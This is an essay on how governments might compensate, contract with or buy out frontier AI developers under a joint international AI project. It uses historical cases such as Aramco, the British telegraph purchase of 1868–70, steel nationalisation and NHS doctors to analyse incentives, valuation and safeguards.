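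The lab and the project would also have to agree on which of the lab's methods each owns. MacAskill gives the project ownership of the work it pays for, but Larkfield would arrive with years of its own research. Under Intelsat's 1964 rules, members' firms could use inventions made under a contract royalty-free for the satellite system, but had to pay for technology the contractor already owned, on fair and reasonable terms. Sharing new inventions would help the other labs compete for the next AI contract, but it would also teach them methods they could use to train frontier models in secret.

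### Work for the labs that lose the contract

Labs that missed the main contract could become subcontractors, for example by preparing training data. In the early satellite business, according to Pelton, large firms dominated and smaller ones tended to get subcontracts. A lab that had recently led the field might hate working for a former rival, and the rival might give it very little work. The project could instead set aside part of the budget for subcontracts and choose the subcontractors itself.

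Rotation would give every lab another chance at the main contract. TRW's win after two Hughes series shows that a buyer can change suppliers, but TRW had plenty of other aerospace work. If three labs took turns on two-year contracts, each would wait four years between contracts, long enough for its best researchers to join whichever lab was working. Smaller research contracts could keep a team together in the meantime, but the project would be paying partly for work it didn't need.

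Guaranteed access to the project's models would help labs with many customers. MacAskill's plan offers cheap, restricted API access to countries in good standing but makes no such promise to firms. Whether to give companies the project's intellectual property, or the right to commercialise it, is another major decision. A losing lab would therefore want its licence in writing before the project chose the winner. It would also want access on the same day as everyone else, including the lab that built the model, which could otherwise spend months designing products for it before release.

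The draft treaty would also allow an outside training run above the project's limit if the project approved it and the developer accepted checks that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. Larkfield, for example, might get permission to train a very large model for drug discovery and own it outright. This could be worth more than a subcontract, but the project would be deciding whether to license a competitor.

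### How Aramco's owners became contractors

In the 1970s, four American oil companies went from owning Saudi Arabia's main oil producer to working for its new owner. The business began in 1933, when the king gave Standard Oil of California an exclusive 60-year concession, according to Time's *Shadow over Aramco*. The company brought in partners, and by the early 1970s it owned the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) with Exxon, Texaco and Mobil.

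The owners resisted at first. In 1971 Aramco's chief negotiator, Frank Jungers, suggested that the government take half the profits from new fields instead of a stake in the company, according to Aramco's official history, *Energy to the World* (McMurray 2024). But Algeria, Libya and Iraq were nationalising foreign oil holdings, and Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, warned the owners to save what they could.

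The Saudi government took 25 percent of Aramco on 1 January 1973. Under the original timetable, given in Oil & Gas Journal's *Embargo of '73 launched era of mutual adjustment*, its stake would have reached 51 percent in 1982, but it reached 60 percent in 1974. The two sides met in Panama City in March 1976. The journalist Frank Kane writes that the Saudis wanted a commitment there to sell all the remaining shares. The White House's *Panama City Aramco Meeting* (1976), a press briefing note, lists fees for continuing services and access to oil among the subjects discussed. The government owned all of Aramco by 1980, and a Saudi company replaced the American one in 1988.

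Aramco's owners received the net book value of its assets, roughly the cost of the wells and equipment less depreciation, and nothing for the oil underground. They also continued to provide services, for a fee usually given as 21 cents a barrel, and could still buy most of the oil. At the 1974 output of 8.2 million barrels a day, the fee would come to about $630 million a year.

The right to buy oil could be worth much more. During the shortage of 1979–81, Saudi Arabia charged several dollars a barrel less than many other exporters. A $2 discount on 7 million barrels a day is worth $5.1 billion a year, eight times the service fee. The advantage disappeared when oil became plentiful. The Los Angeles Times' *Aramco agreed to buy Saudi crude at fixed prices* (1987) reports that the four former owners rejected an offer of fixed volumes at fixed prices that January.

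Aramco's foreign staff mostly kept working as before, and Yamani made clear that he valued their expertise. But the company was also training Saudis to replace them. By 1976, according to McMurray, Saudis held 46 percent of supervisory positions. A lab under contract to a joint project might likewise be training its replacement, which could be the project's own staff or the AI the project was building.

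The four oil companies that owned Aramco had refineries and filling stations that needed crude, and Saudi Arabia needed their customers. A developer with popular products would be in a similar position, and might gain more from cheap access to the project's models than from a service fee. But the Aramco settlement included all four owners, whereas a project that hired one lab would leave the others out. Saudi Arabia also had plenty of oil to sell, while a cautious AI project might release very little.

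### What a ten-year contract is worth

Suppose the project offers the larger version of Larkfield a choice between cash and a ten-year contract. The contract pays $100 billion a year, of which Larkfield keeps 20 percent as profit. If r is the discount rate and h is the chance each year that the project cancels the contract, then

value = $20 billion × (x + x² + … + x¹⁰), where x = (1 − h) ÷ (1 + r)

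The table uses a 10 percent discount rate.

| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Total payments over ten years | $1,000bn |
| Total profit | $200bn |
| Value today, with no risk of cancellation | $123bn |
| Value today, with a 5% yearly risk | $97bn |
| Value today, with a 10% yearly risk | $78bn |
| Value today, with a 20% yearly risk | $51bn |

With a 10 percent yearly risk of cancellation, the trillion-dollar contract is worth no more than $78 billion in cash. To match Larkfield's acceptance price of $135 billion, the project would have to order about $173 billion of work a year, well above the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Covering the full $700 billion loss would take about $900 billion in orders a year.

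A cancellation fee of two years' profit, paid by the project, would raise the contract's value from $78 billion to about $95 billion. But the profit margin could easily be lower. American law generally limits the fixed fee on cost-plus-fixed-fee research contracts to 15 percent of the estimated cost, or about 13 percent of the total payment. At that margin, and without a cancellation fee, the contract is worth about $51 billion.

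A contract saves governments money only if they need the work. In that case they would have to pay some firm a profit anyway, so choosing Larkfield adds little cost. Otherwise, they spend $100 billion a year to give Larkfield $20 billion in profit.

### Loyal suppliers and a larger project

A contract that the project can cancel gives Larkfield a continuing financial reason to cooperate, whereas a lump sum gives it none after payment unless the government can reclaim the money. Assuming the same 10 percent yearly risk of cancellation for other reasons, the rest of the contract is still worth about $57 billion after five years. If Larkfield could gain $30 billion by reopening its fight against the project, it would wait until the rest of the contract was worth less than that, about two years before the end. The project should therefore settle the renewal before then.

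This kind of dependence can extend to politics, as it did for Aramco's owners. In 1973, while the owners still held most of the company, Jungers toured the United States and urged 38 chief executives to support a more balanced policy on the Arab-Israeli conflict. Mobil bought newspaper advertisements on the subject. When Saudi Arabia imposed its oil embargo that October, Aramco obeyed orders to cut off supplies to the American military. Jungers said the alternative was complete nationalisation.

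The threat of cancellation could also discourage useful criticism. A lab that found a dangerous flaw in the project's model might keep quiet for fear of losing its next order. The contract could list the grounds for cancellation and protect staff who report safety problems, but the project could still punish the lab by not renewing it.

Suppliers also have a reason to want a larger project. Pelton recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning that the alliance between the Pentagon and its contractors could lead to political abuse and overspending. Suppose Larkfield makes a 20 percent profit on a $100 billion training run, and the project is considering a run three times as large. The larger run would raise Larkfield's profit from $20 billion to $60 billion, so a lobbying campaign that made the larger run 10 percentage points more likely would be worth $4 billion to the firm.

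A contractor can have reasons besides profit to take on a large project. In 1975 the Saudi government asked Aramco to build a gas system, which Aramco later estimated would cost $12–14 billion. The American shareholders saw little profit in it, but Jungers welcomed it as a way to make them and their managers more important to the country. An AI lab might similarly propose ambitious new models to make itself harder to replace.

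A fee that didn't rise with the size of the training run would weaken the incentive to expand the run. The project could also keep paying the fee during a safety pause, which would otherwise cost Larkfield $20 billion a year. Testing contracts could encourage delay, since a firm that charges by the day earns more when tests take longer.

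## How firms could exploit a promise of payment, and safeguards against it

A promise of compensation can change what firms do long before governments pay anything. Larkfield might build data centres that it expects a ban to make useless, refuse a reasonable offer in the hope of a better one, or accept payment and keep fighting the ban. People with no AI business might start one to qualify for compensation.

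### Building things that will soon be worthless

Suppose Larkfield is deciding whether to spend $50 billion on a data centre for frontier training. The centre will be worth $60 billion if frontier training stays legal and nothing if governments ban it, and the chance of a ban is 40 percent. On average it is worth 0.6 × 60, or $36 billion, so Larkfield shouldn't build it.

If governments promised to compensate owners in full, Larkfield would get $60 billion whether or not the ban came, so it would build the centre and make $10 billion. Taxpayers would pay $24 billion on average, leaving everyone together $14 billion worse off. Refunding only the construction cost wouldn't solve the problem, because the centre would still be worth $56 billion to Larkfield on average.

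*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) studied the same problem for land that a government might take. It found that if the government's decision doesn't depend on how owners use the land, paying nothing is efficient and paying in full is not. *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation* (Miceli and Segerson, 2007) explains that the inefficiency comes from payments that rise with investment. A lump sum doesn't cause it, because the sum stays the same whatever the owner builds, and paying nothing is one such lump sum. If governments promised Larkfield a fixed $100 billion in the event of a ban, building the data centre wouldn't increase the payment, so Larkfield wouldn't build it.

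With AI, overbuilding could be dangerous as well as wasteful. Larkfield could train models in the new centre until the ban took effect, so the promise might speed up the race that the joint project is supposed to end. But the project might have a use for the centre. If the centre were worth $40 billion to the project after a ban, its average value would be $52 billion and Larkfield would be right to build it.

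Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument to changes in government policy generally. He argued that uncertainty about government policy is in many ways like any other uncertainty. Nobody compensates a company when a rival invents a better product, and investors allow for that risk when they decide what to build. According to Adler's *Legal Transitions*, Kaplow argued that compensation weakens the incentive to anticipate desirable changes in the law, and that investors who dislike the risk could insure against it. Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, found government relief inefficient even if private insurance also makes people less careful.

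However, Masur and Nash (2010) object that the private market doesn't provide this insurance. Insuring against a frontier ban would be especially hard because the ban would hit every developer on the same day, leaving an insurer with no unaffected customers to spread the cost over. Founders and staff mostly can't protect themselves by owning many kinds of company, as ordinary shareholders can.

A government that pays nothing may also ignore the damage it does. Suppose a monopoly on frontier AI would bring the public $500 billion in benefits but cost Larkfield's owners $700 billion. Officials who look only at the budget will see a gain of $500 billion. Blume and his co-authors call this "fiscal illusion" and accept that compensation may be necessary to correct it.

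Refusing compensation can also cause overbuilding. Suppose the new data centre would win Larkfield so many customers that the chance of a ban fell from 40 to 35 percent. Without compensation, that reduction is worth 0.05 × $700 billion, or $35 billion, to Larkfield. The centre itself is worth another $39 billion, so Larkfield would be willing to spend $50 billion on it. Blume and colleagues therefore conclude that neither full compensation nor none is generally efficient when owners can influence the government's decision.

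Miceli (2007), *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes this problem, finding that the compensation rule makes no difference to how much landowners invest. But the landowners in his model also authorise how much land the government acquires, and the shareholders of AI companies are too small a part of the electorate to do anything similar.

A fixed sum based on each firm's position at an early date seems the best compromise. Larkfield can't increase the sum by building more, and the government still has to raise the money. A fixed sum does less to stop Larkfield from making itself too popular to ban, unless it is close to Larkfield's full loss from a ban.

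### Firms founded to collect

Suppose a law promises at least $1 billion to every developer that a ban shuts out, the chance of a ban is 40 percent, and setting up a lab that looks like a frontier developer costs $300 million. The expected payment per lab is at least $400 million, so founding one is profitable on average even if it never trains a useful model. If fifty such labs appear, governments could owe them at least $50 billion. Some founders may be sincere, since the promise also makes start-ups with no hope of success a good investment.

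Governments could limit payment to firms that had trained a model above a certain size before a cut-off date, which cloud companies' records could help to confirm. They could also set one total payment for the whole industry, as Britain did for coal. Newcomers would then take money from established developers instead of taxpayers, which would give those developers a reason to expose sham firms. They would also have a reason to accuse genuine small rivals of being shams, so an independent body should decide which firms qualify.

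Established firms can exaggerate too. Larkfield could announce a $200 billion training run that it never meant to pay for and then claim the lost profits. It could also file a weak lawsuit in the hope of a settlement. If governments paid $1 billion to settle it, other companies would learn that weak lawsuits can be profitable. Paying only for proven losses avoids rewarding threats, though it may not satisfy a firm with a real chance of blocking the project.

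### Shareholders who refuse to sell

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed why it can be hard to buy a company with many small shareholders, even when the buyer would run it better. Suppose Larkfield's shares trade at $100, and the project could make them worth $150 by giving Larkfield the monopoly on frontier AI. The project offers $120. A shareholder with a few hundred shares knows that her own decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds without her, the shares she kept will be worth $150, and if it fails, she has lost nothing by refusing. Every shareholder reasons the same way, so the bid fails, although all of them would have gained from selling at $120.

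*Activism and Takeovers* argues that shareholders will sell only if the price already includes the expected improvement. A price of $150 would meet that condition, but the project would then pay the shareholders everything it hoped to gain.

The incentive reverses if the project plans to close Larkfield's frontier business and the shares would fall to $30 as a result. An offer of $60 could then succeed, because a shareholder who expects the others to sell would rather have $60 than $30. Yet if nobody sold, the shares would be worth $100 and all the shareholders would be better off. They could fairly call the offer coercive, and many would sue. Promising late sellers the same price would remove the pressure to sell.

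Large shareholders behave differently because they know that a bid may fail without them. Neither Amazon nor Google could assume that a bid for Anthropic would succeed without its support, but each could still bargain for a higher price.

Company law already limits the power of small shareholders to hold out. In the United States, a merger that wins the necessary votes generally binds all shareholders, and those who object can usually only ask a court for a better price. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyse a mechanism for overcoming free-riding that they describe as close to American takeover law. A compulsory purchase law goes further, since it doesn't need a shareholder vote.

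Whole companies can hold out as well. Miceli and Segerson describe a road builder who has bought most of the land along a route and needs the last few plots. Each remaining owner can demand far more than the land is worth, because a refusal could leave the road unfinished. Suppose the joint project would produce $500 billion more than it costs to compensate five developers for their losses, but only if it can buy all five. Once four have sold, the fifth can ask for nearly the whole $500 billion on top of compensation for its own loss. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to sell first.

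Compulsory purchase ends this because owners can no longer refuse to sell and are instead entitled to a price, normally market value. Miceli and Segerson note that this may be less than owners would accept in a voluntary sale, but nobody can observe what an owner would accept, and owners would exaggerate if asked. A founder who values control of her company would therefore get nothing extra for it. A legally secure ban works in much the same way, since a developer that refuses the offer has to stop training anyway. Neither measure helps with a developer outside the member countries.

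### Promises that neither side can enforce

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain easily and make binding contracts will reach an efficient outcome, regardless of who starts with the legal rights. If so, whenever a joint project would benefit the public more than it costs the developers, the public should be able to pay them to agree. Daron Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why political bargains often fail. The state can enforce contracts between private parties, but no higher authority can make the state keep its own promises. A group that gives up its power also loses its means of holding others to their promises. People may therefore block a change that could have made everyone better off.

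Suppose the project would be worth $300 billion to the public if Larkfield stopped opposing it, and Larkfield would do so for $135 billion in cash. If the government promises to pay later, and Larkfield thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that future governments will pay, it will want a promise of about $338 billion. A government that means to honour the promise will refuse, because that is more than the project is worth. If the government pays at once instead, it may think there is a 60 percent chance that Larkfield will take the money and defeat the project anyway. The expected benefit is then only $120 billion, less than the $135 billion payment. The two sides therefore fail to agree on either arrangement, though both would gain from a deal if they could trust each other.

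*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the theory. Groups reached better outcomes when the rules gave them more ways to commit themselves, even when some players could do so more easily than others.

At least in the United States, courts make a broken government promise less of a problem than the theory suggests. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government was free to change the law but had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. Larkfield would therefore be safer with a signed contract than with a promise in a statute, though enforcing the contract might take years in court.

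Larkfield's side of the deal is harder to secure. After accepting $135 billion, its shareholders could put $20 billion into a lab in a country that had refused to join the project. The lab might hire Larkfield's former researchers, and Larkfield could truthfully say it had trained nothing itself. The United States already restricts some American investment in Chinese AI, but an agreement among the member countries would have to cover many more destinations and follow money through funds whose owners are hard to identify.

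### Buying the telegraphs, 1868–70

In the 1860s, private companies ran most of Britain's inland telegraphs, largely on wires along the railways. Newspapers and chambers of commerce complained about the companies' prices and service, and the Post Office wanted to take over the networks. Frank Scudamore, the official behind the plan, reported that the companies' property and rights could be bought for less than £2.4 million.

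According to Hansard (1868), the bill the government introduced in April 1868 offered the companies the capital their shareholders had paid in, plus whatever an arbitrator awarded for the expected growth of their income and for the compulsory sale. The Board of Trade, a government department, was to choose the arbitrator. The companies called the arrangement confiscation and refused. Scudamore was then willing to pay £150, the highest price their shares had ever reached, plus 15 percent. The companies held out again and got twenty times their annual net profits. The Postmaster General told Parliament that the agreements used profits for the year to 30 June 1868 (Hansard, July 1869).

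Opposition collapsed within weeks. The Chancellor, George Ward Hunt, said the companies became "much more amenable to reason". The railways had feared for the safety of their own messages, but they too settled one after another, beginning with the Scottish ones.

George Goschen, a banker and MP on the committee examining the bill, complained that the committee had lost its best source of criticism. The opponents' lawyers had attended at first, but once their clients settled, only the MPs were left to cross-examine the government's witnesses. The inquiry into a £6 million purchase lasted nine days. When another member suggested that Scudamore had bought off every critic, Scudamore replied that they were free to speak.

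The cost kept rising:

| When | Amount | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scudamore's first report | £2.4m | the companies |
| Spring 1868 | £4m | Hunt's rough estimate for the purchase |
| July 1868 | £6m | upper estimate for companies and railways |
| July 1869 | £7m | companies, railways and first extensions |
| 1875 | about £10m | all capital spent so far |

*Act 32 and 33 Victoria cap 73*, the Telegraph Act of 1869, put the companies' share at £5,715,048. The railways' claims took until 1879 to settle and probably cost about £2 million, nearly three times what ministers had allowed for.

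Some of the increase had an innocent explanation. Hunt said that the government was buying more than it had first planned, including a cable to the Continent, and had found the business to be more profitable than it had thought. But Goschen pointed out that witnesses had valued the companies' physical assets at £2.2 million. He said the rest of the £6 million was for goodwill, buying up interests and "the eagerness to do the thing in a hurry". The government wanted to finish before the parliamentary session ended.

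Investors noticed how good the terms were. The MP William Fowler said that a £100 share in the largest company, the Electric and International, rose from £153 in January 1868 to £255 in July 1869 (Hansard, 1869). Its profits rose by only about 18 percent between 1867 and 1868. Shares in Reuter's Telegraph Company, which owned the Continental cable, rose from about £16 to £70 in fifteen months.

The formula also rewarded companies for neglecting their equipment. At twenty years' purchase, every £1,000 cut from maintenance in the chosen year raised the price by £20,000. When the companies agreed to the formula, that year had only just ended and Parliament hadn't seen the accounts for its second half. Robert Torrens, another MP, said that four companies had spent £130,000 a year on maintenance before they expected a sale, while six were now spending £103,000. If that whole saving fell in the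 chosen year, it added £540,000 to the price. The Post Office later had to spend about £500,000 on overdue repairs. Owners who expect a payment based on profit will spend too little, whereas the overbuilding that Blume and his co-authors describe happens when owners expect a payment based on cost.

The railways asked to be paid for an opportunity they had not yet used, which Goschen described as the chance to "put the screw on the telegraph companies" when their leases to those companies ran out. One witness told the committee that he had a prospectus for a rival company in his pocket. Goschen doubted that he would succeed, but the 1868 bill did not stop anyone from competing with the Post Office.

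William Henry Smith, an MP and a director of the Electric and International, said in 1869 that the companies had never wanted to sell and had agreed very reluctantly. He argued that profits had grown so fast since the agreement that the government was really paying sixteen years' purchase instead of twenty.

The 1868 Act still allowed Parliament to back out. The agreements would lapse unless Parliament voted the money by the end of the next session. If they lapsed, the companies would receive only their expenses. A general election had brought in a new government, and two of its ministers, Goschen and Hugh Childers, had attacked the terms in opposition. The new government still paid in full, and the Post Office took over the telegraphs in February 1870. A later government can therefore keep an expensive promise that it dislikes and could legally abandon.

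The government was less careful to keep its word to the public. In 1868 it had said that the Post Office didn't need a legal monopoly, and the committee had agreed by six votes to one, but the 1869 Act created a monopoly. This protected the state against new rivals and against former owners who might have used the purchase money to start again. But it let down any would-be competitors who had relied on the 1868 statement, who had only speeches to point to and not signed agreements like the companies'.

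The economist William Stanley Jevons had supported the purchase in 1867, but by 1875 he considered it a financial "blunder". In *Methods of Social Reform and Other Papers*, he calculated that the capital cost had been at least four times the estimate. Scudamore had allowed £100,000 for extending the network, which actually cost several million. The service was popular, and the number of messages had more than tripled. But Scudamore had promised a net revenue of at least £200,000 a year, and in the year to March 1875 it was £36,725.

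Most of this had little to do with the price paid for the companies. Jevons mainly blamed higher salaries, too many staff and the mistaken belief that telegrams, like letters, would become much cheaper to handle in large numbers. At 3½ percent, the rate Hunt had used, interest on the £5.7 million came to about £200,000 a year. If the companies had accepted ten years' purchase, the interest would still have been £100,000, far more than the telegraphs earned. Jevons's own guess at the purchase price, about £2.5 million, was also less than half the actual figure.

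### Safeguards that governments can apply themselves

An early cut-off date is the most useful safeguard because it helps against overbuilding, new claimants and share prices that rise in expectation of a generous deal. Governments should use it to decide both which firms qualify and how much each receives. The telegraph agreements instead used a year in which the companies already expected to sell. The main drawback is that firms have less reason to make worthwhile investments after the date, such as protecting their model weights from theft. To reduce this problem, governments could refund spending they had approved in advance, as Britain did for the coal companies.

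An offer that shrinks with delay gives firms a reason to settle early. In 1868 the companies gained by refusing, because each new offer was better than the last. If the offer is a multiple of profits, the multiple has to fall faster than profits grow. Scudamore told the committee that the companies' profits were growing by at least 10 percent a year, so Parliament would pay more if it waited, even if it cut the price by one year's purchase (one year's profit) each year. A company earning £100,000 a year would cost £2 million at twenty years' purchase. Four years later it would be earning about £146,000 and would cost £2.34 million at sixteen. An AI developer can grow much faster than that, so the offer should be a dollar amount that falls on fixed dates, such as $135 billion in the first three months and $5 billion less each month after that.

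Larkfield will ignore the deadlines if it expects the government to come back with more. Putting the schedule into law helps, because ministers would then need a new law to improve the offer. A promise of equal terms also helps. If the first four developers to settle are entitled to whatever the fifth gets, an extra $50 billion for the fifth costs the government $250 billion, so the fifth has less reason to expect it. But equal terms also prevent the government from making cheap separate deals.

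Equal terms can't always mean the same formula. The London and Provincial, a small telegraph company, had never covered its costs, so a price of twenty years' profits would have given it nothing. It received a price based on its shares instead. OpenAI also loses money and would need a similar exception. The *Telegraph Act 1868* also gave companies a right, in certain circumstances, to make the Postmaster General buy them. A similar right would protect a small developer that the government might otherwise ban without compensation.

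Staged payments reduce how much each side has to trust the other. The government could give Larkfield $45 billion when it dropped its lawsuits and closed its frontier training runs, followed by $9 billion a year for ten years, plus interest. If Larkfield broke the agreement after four yearly payments, it would lose the remaining $54 billion. But the stages should match what Larkfield gives up. Once its research team has broken up, Larkfield can't easily return to frontier work, and a government that still owed it most of the money would be tempted to stop paying. A third party could hold the later payments in a separate account and release them when inspectors confirmed that Larkfield had complied.

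### Safeguards that depend on the firm

Delaying payment protects a government better than a repayment clause does. Larkfield could repay $135 billion if it kept a products business worth $300 billion. A developer that had sold everything and distributed the money to its shareholders could not repay it, and courts would be reluctant to make a pension fund return its share because the founder had opened a new lab. Governments could ask the largest owners to guarantee repayment, but those owners would want more money in return.

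Limits on restarting frontier work are fairly easy to enforce inside the member countries, where inspectors and cloud companies can look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs. The limits also apply to everyone, including firms that were never paid. Contracts with individuals are harder to enforce. California, where many of the developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from working for a competitor, but it makes an exception for owners who sell a business. A founder who sold her shares could therefore be held to a promise to stay out of frontier AI, while a salaried researcher generally could not. Outside the member countries, governments would depend on chip export controls and investment limits, and a determined investor might get around both.

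Promises not to speak or lobby are the hardest to enforce, and governments probably shouldn't ask for them. In *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), a woman had settled a claim of police misconduct for $63,000 and agreed not to discuss it. The city withheld half the money after she answered critics online. A federal appeals court ruled that her promise was unenforceable because the public's interest in free criticism of officials outweighed the city's interest in her silence. The ruling doesn't settle whether a company with expensive lawyers could be held to such a promise, and one of the three judges disagreed. But if a government tried to recover $135 billion because Larkfield's chief executive had criticised the project in a newspaper, it would face the same objection and a lot of bad publicity.

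Governments would also be unwise to pay a firm for its silence. Larkfield's engineers might be among the few people outside the project able to recognise a dangerous mistake, much as the telegraph companies' managers could have challenged Scudamore's figures. One telegraph company's chairman had published a pamphlet predicting that cheap telegrams wouldn't pay, and Jevons later judged his reasons conclusive. Governments would do better to pay for acts they can check, such as withdrawing a lawsuit, transferring a data centre or ending a training run, and leave the firm free to speak.

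## Whether payment has ended opposition, and who objects to it

In 1868, a generous offer ended the British telegraph companies' opposition within weeks. Eighty years later, Britain's steel owners kept resisting even after the government had set a price, paid it and taken over their companies. Most other industries and professions that governments have paid fall between these two cases, and what they did after being paid often had little to do with the amount.

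### Steel, 1948–67

Steel was the last big purchase of Britain's 1945–51 Labour government. *Relations between British Steel and its Employees* (Bamber, 1984) calls it the most "complex and bitterly contested" of the post-war nationalisations. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, told the Commons in November 1948 that the state would buy 107 companies at their Stock Exchange share prices (Hansard, 1948). He said nearly everyone who had bought steel shares in the previous ten years or so would get back more than they had paid. The companies would keep their names, managers and customers.

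Investors objected that the price was too low. The government controlled steel prices and had pressed all companies to hold down their dividends. Steel firms had reinvested the profits in their plants, and their defenders argued that share prices therefore understated what shareholders owned (summarised in Hansard (1949)). One MP compared the government to a barrow boy who throws dirty water over a rival's fruit in the hope of buying it cheaply. Strauss replied that a council buying a rent-controlled house pays the controlled price, and that steel shares had at least kept pace with similar industrial shares for two years. His second point suggests that fear of nationalisation hadn't depressed the price, but it doesn't answer the complaint about dividends, because companies in every industry had held them down.

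In July 1950 Strauss invited the owners' trade body, the Iron and Steel Federation, to suggest people for the corporation that would hold the shares (Hansard, 1950), but the industry's leaders refused to serve. Winston Churchill, then Leader of the Opposition, promised that a Conservative government would repeal the Act whether or not the takeover had happened. Herbert Morrison, for the government, accused the employers and the Conservatives of sabotage (Hansard, *Iron and Steel Nationalisation*). The state took over 92 companies on 15 February 1951 (Grace's Guide, *Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain*). The corporation's chairman invited the former owners to a cocktail party, and one of them told *Time* that he wasn't going.

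The Federation had formally recognised the corporation by July 1951 (Hansard (1951)). But the Conservatives won the election that October, and in 1953 they set up an agency to sell the companies back. By November 1954 it had sold about half of what the state had bought (Hansard (1954)). The book value of the agency's holdings fell from £364.3 million in July 1953 to about £155 million nine years later, according to Hansard's *Iron and Steel Industry*.

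Critics on the left said the old owners had profited twice. Kidron (1954), in *The Steel Scandal*, pointed out that the state had paid £21.35 million for the English Steel Corporation and that its former owners had bought back control for £10 million. This comparison is misleading because the state kept the company's preference shares and debentures. Ministers reported that the state had paid £106.3 million in compensation for all the companies sold by June 1954 and received £68.5 million from the sales, while the agency still held £46.8 million in securities (Hansard (1954)). The state roughly broke even if those securities were worth their face value, which they may not have been. John Hynd, the Labour MP who led the attack on the sales, admitted that it was extremely difficult to say whether United Steel, the largest company, had been sold at a profit or a loss (Hansard (1953)).

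The new owners were no more secure than the old ones. Labour warned buyers that it would take the industry back (Hansard, *Iron and Steel Companies*), and steel shares slipped when a Labour leader repeated the threat (The Spectator, *Company Notes*). Labour renationalised most of the industry in 1967, and a Conservative government privatised it again in 1988 (Tata Steel).

The steel owners had good reasons to keep fighting in 1950. They would receive the same government bonds whether they helped or obstructed. Labour's majority had shrunk to five seats that February, and the party most likely to replace it had promised to undo the purchase. Strauss had also left the companies intact, which made them easy to sell because each still had its own managers and accounts. If a joint AI project bought several developers and left them running separately, a later government could sell them within a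 few years.

### The doctors, 1946–48

Aneurin Bevan, the Labour health minister, needed doctors to staff the National Health Service (NHS), which opened on 5 July 1948. He offered hospital specialists, known in Britain as consultants, a regular salary for hospital work that many had done unpaid. They could also keep treating private patients, even inside NHS hospitals. In *Thirty years ago* (1978), a set of interviews in the British Medical Journal, a former secretary of the British Medical Association (BMA) recalled that consultants were told they could "virtually carry on as before". Bevan said that he had stuffed their mouths with gold. Greener (2006), in *Where are the medical voices raised in protest?*, writes that the offer split the profession and gave Bevan leverage over the other doctors.

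Retiring family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs) had been able to sell the goodwill of their practices, which mostly meant their patients, to a successor. The *National Health Service Act, 1946 Part 4* made such sales a crime and set aside £66 million to compensate GPs for the loss. Bevan had first offered £1 million.

Only doctors who had joined by the opening day could claim. If fewer than 17,700 joined, the fund shrank by about £3,690 for each missing doctor. That was close to an average share, so those who joined gained nothing when others stayed out. Most would be paid only when they retired or died, with interest at 2¾ percent in the meantime.

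The doctors turned all this down at first. A meeting of consultants and specialists rejected Bevan's scheme by 766 votes to 11 in January 1948 (Hansard, 1948). In a BMA poll the next month, 88 percent of the doctors who replied opposed serving in the NHS. In March the presidents of the three royal colleges, which represented the consultants, suggested a compromise. Many doctors feared that the state would make them full-time salaried employees, and in April Bevan promised a law that would stop him from doing so by regulation.

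In the next poll, only 52 percent voted against serving (13,891 to 12,799), according to The Spectator's *The Doctors Decide* (1948). The BMA had said it would advise refusal only if 13,000 GPs were against serving. Only 9,588 GPs were, so it told its members to join, and over 90 percent of GPs had done so by July (Corrigan, *Just what was the BMA opposing in 1948?*).

The £66 million was already law when the doctors voted against the scheme in February, and the amount had not changed when they joined, so it can't explain why they changed their minds. Bevan's promise about salaries and the approaching deadline probably both helped. The historian Locke (2024) explains that the old health insurance scheme, which provided many GPs with most of their patient income, would end on the opening day. Many GPs also had debts from buying their practices, typically for about two years' income. A GP who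 stayed out would lose both the insurance patients and the compensation. The BMA's chairman described GPs as being "in a cleft stick". The compensation influenced them mainly because they would lose it if they refused to join.

The settlement held, but within two years GPs were threatening to resign together over their pay. The government was also slow to pay the compensation. By April 1957 it had paid £21 million, and over 11,000 of about 15,000 claims in England and Wales were outstanding (Hansard (1957)). Nearly 1,400 doctors had borrowed against money they were still owed. In 1971 £7.9 million was still unpaid, and it had lost 58 percent of its value to inflation since 1948 (Hansard (1971)).

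The consultants' right to private practice caused trouble for longer. Bevan himself complained on the NHS's tenth anniversary that some consultants let private patients jump the waiting list (Nuffield Trust's *1958–1967*). The issue led to industrial action in the mid-1970s (Nuffield Trust's *Chronology*). But the doctors stayed in the NHS, and GPs still can't sell the goodwill of an NHS practice.

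### Commonwealth & Southern, 1939

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency founded in 1933, built dams and sold cheap electricity in the territory of Commonwealth & Southern, a private power company worth about $1 billion. Wendell Willkie, the company's president, fought the TVA for six years. He also had a standing offer to sell the government his whole company before competition destroyed it piece by piece, according to Time's *Brutal Doctrine*.

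Willkie asked $90 million for the Tennessee subsidiary, and the TVA offered $57 million (Financial History (2022)). Eighteen utilities had asked the courts to declare the TVA Act unconstitutional. They lost before a panel of federal judges, as Time reported, and again in the Supreme Court in January 1939. The next month Willkie agreed to sell for $78.4 million, about two-thirds of the way from the TVA's bid to his asking price. That was a surprisingly good result after losing in court. The TVA and the Tennessee towns wanted his customers and power lines, and without a sale they would have had to build a second network beside his.

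Most of the money went to people who hadn't led the fight. Time's *Appomattox Court House* reported that the subsidiary's bondholders and preferred stockholders were paid in full, leaving Commonwealth & Southern about $8 million. The day after the handover, Willkie ran a full-page newspaper advertisement complaining that Tennessee had paid about four-fifths of the business's real value. But within a week his company announced a $4 million power station in Alabama it would never have dared to build during the dispute, and signed a ten-year contract to buy about $100,000 of electricity a month from the TVA.

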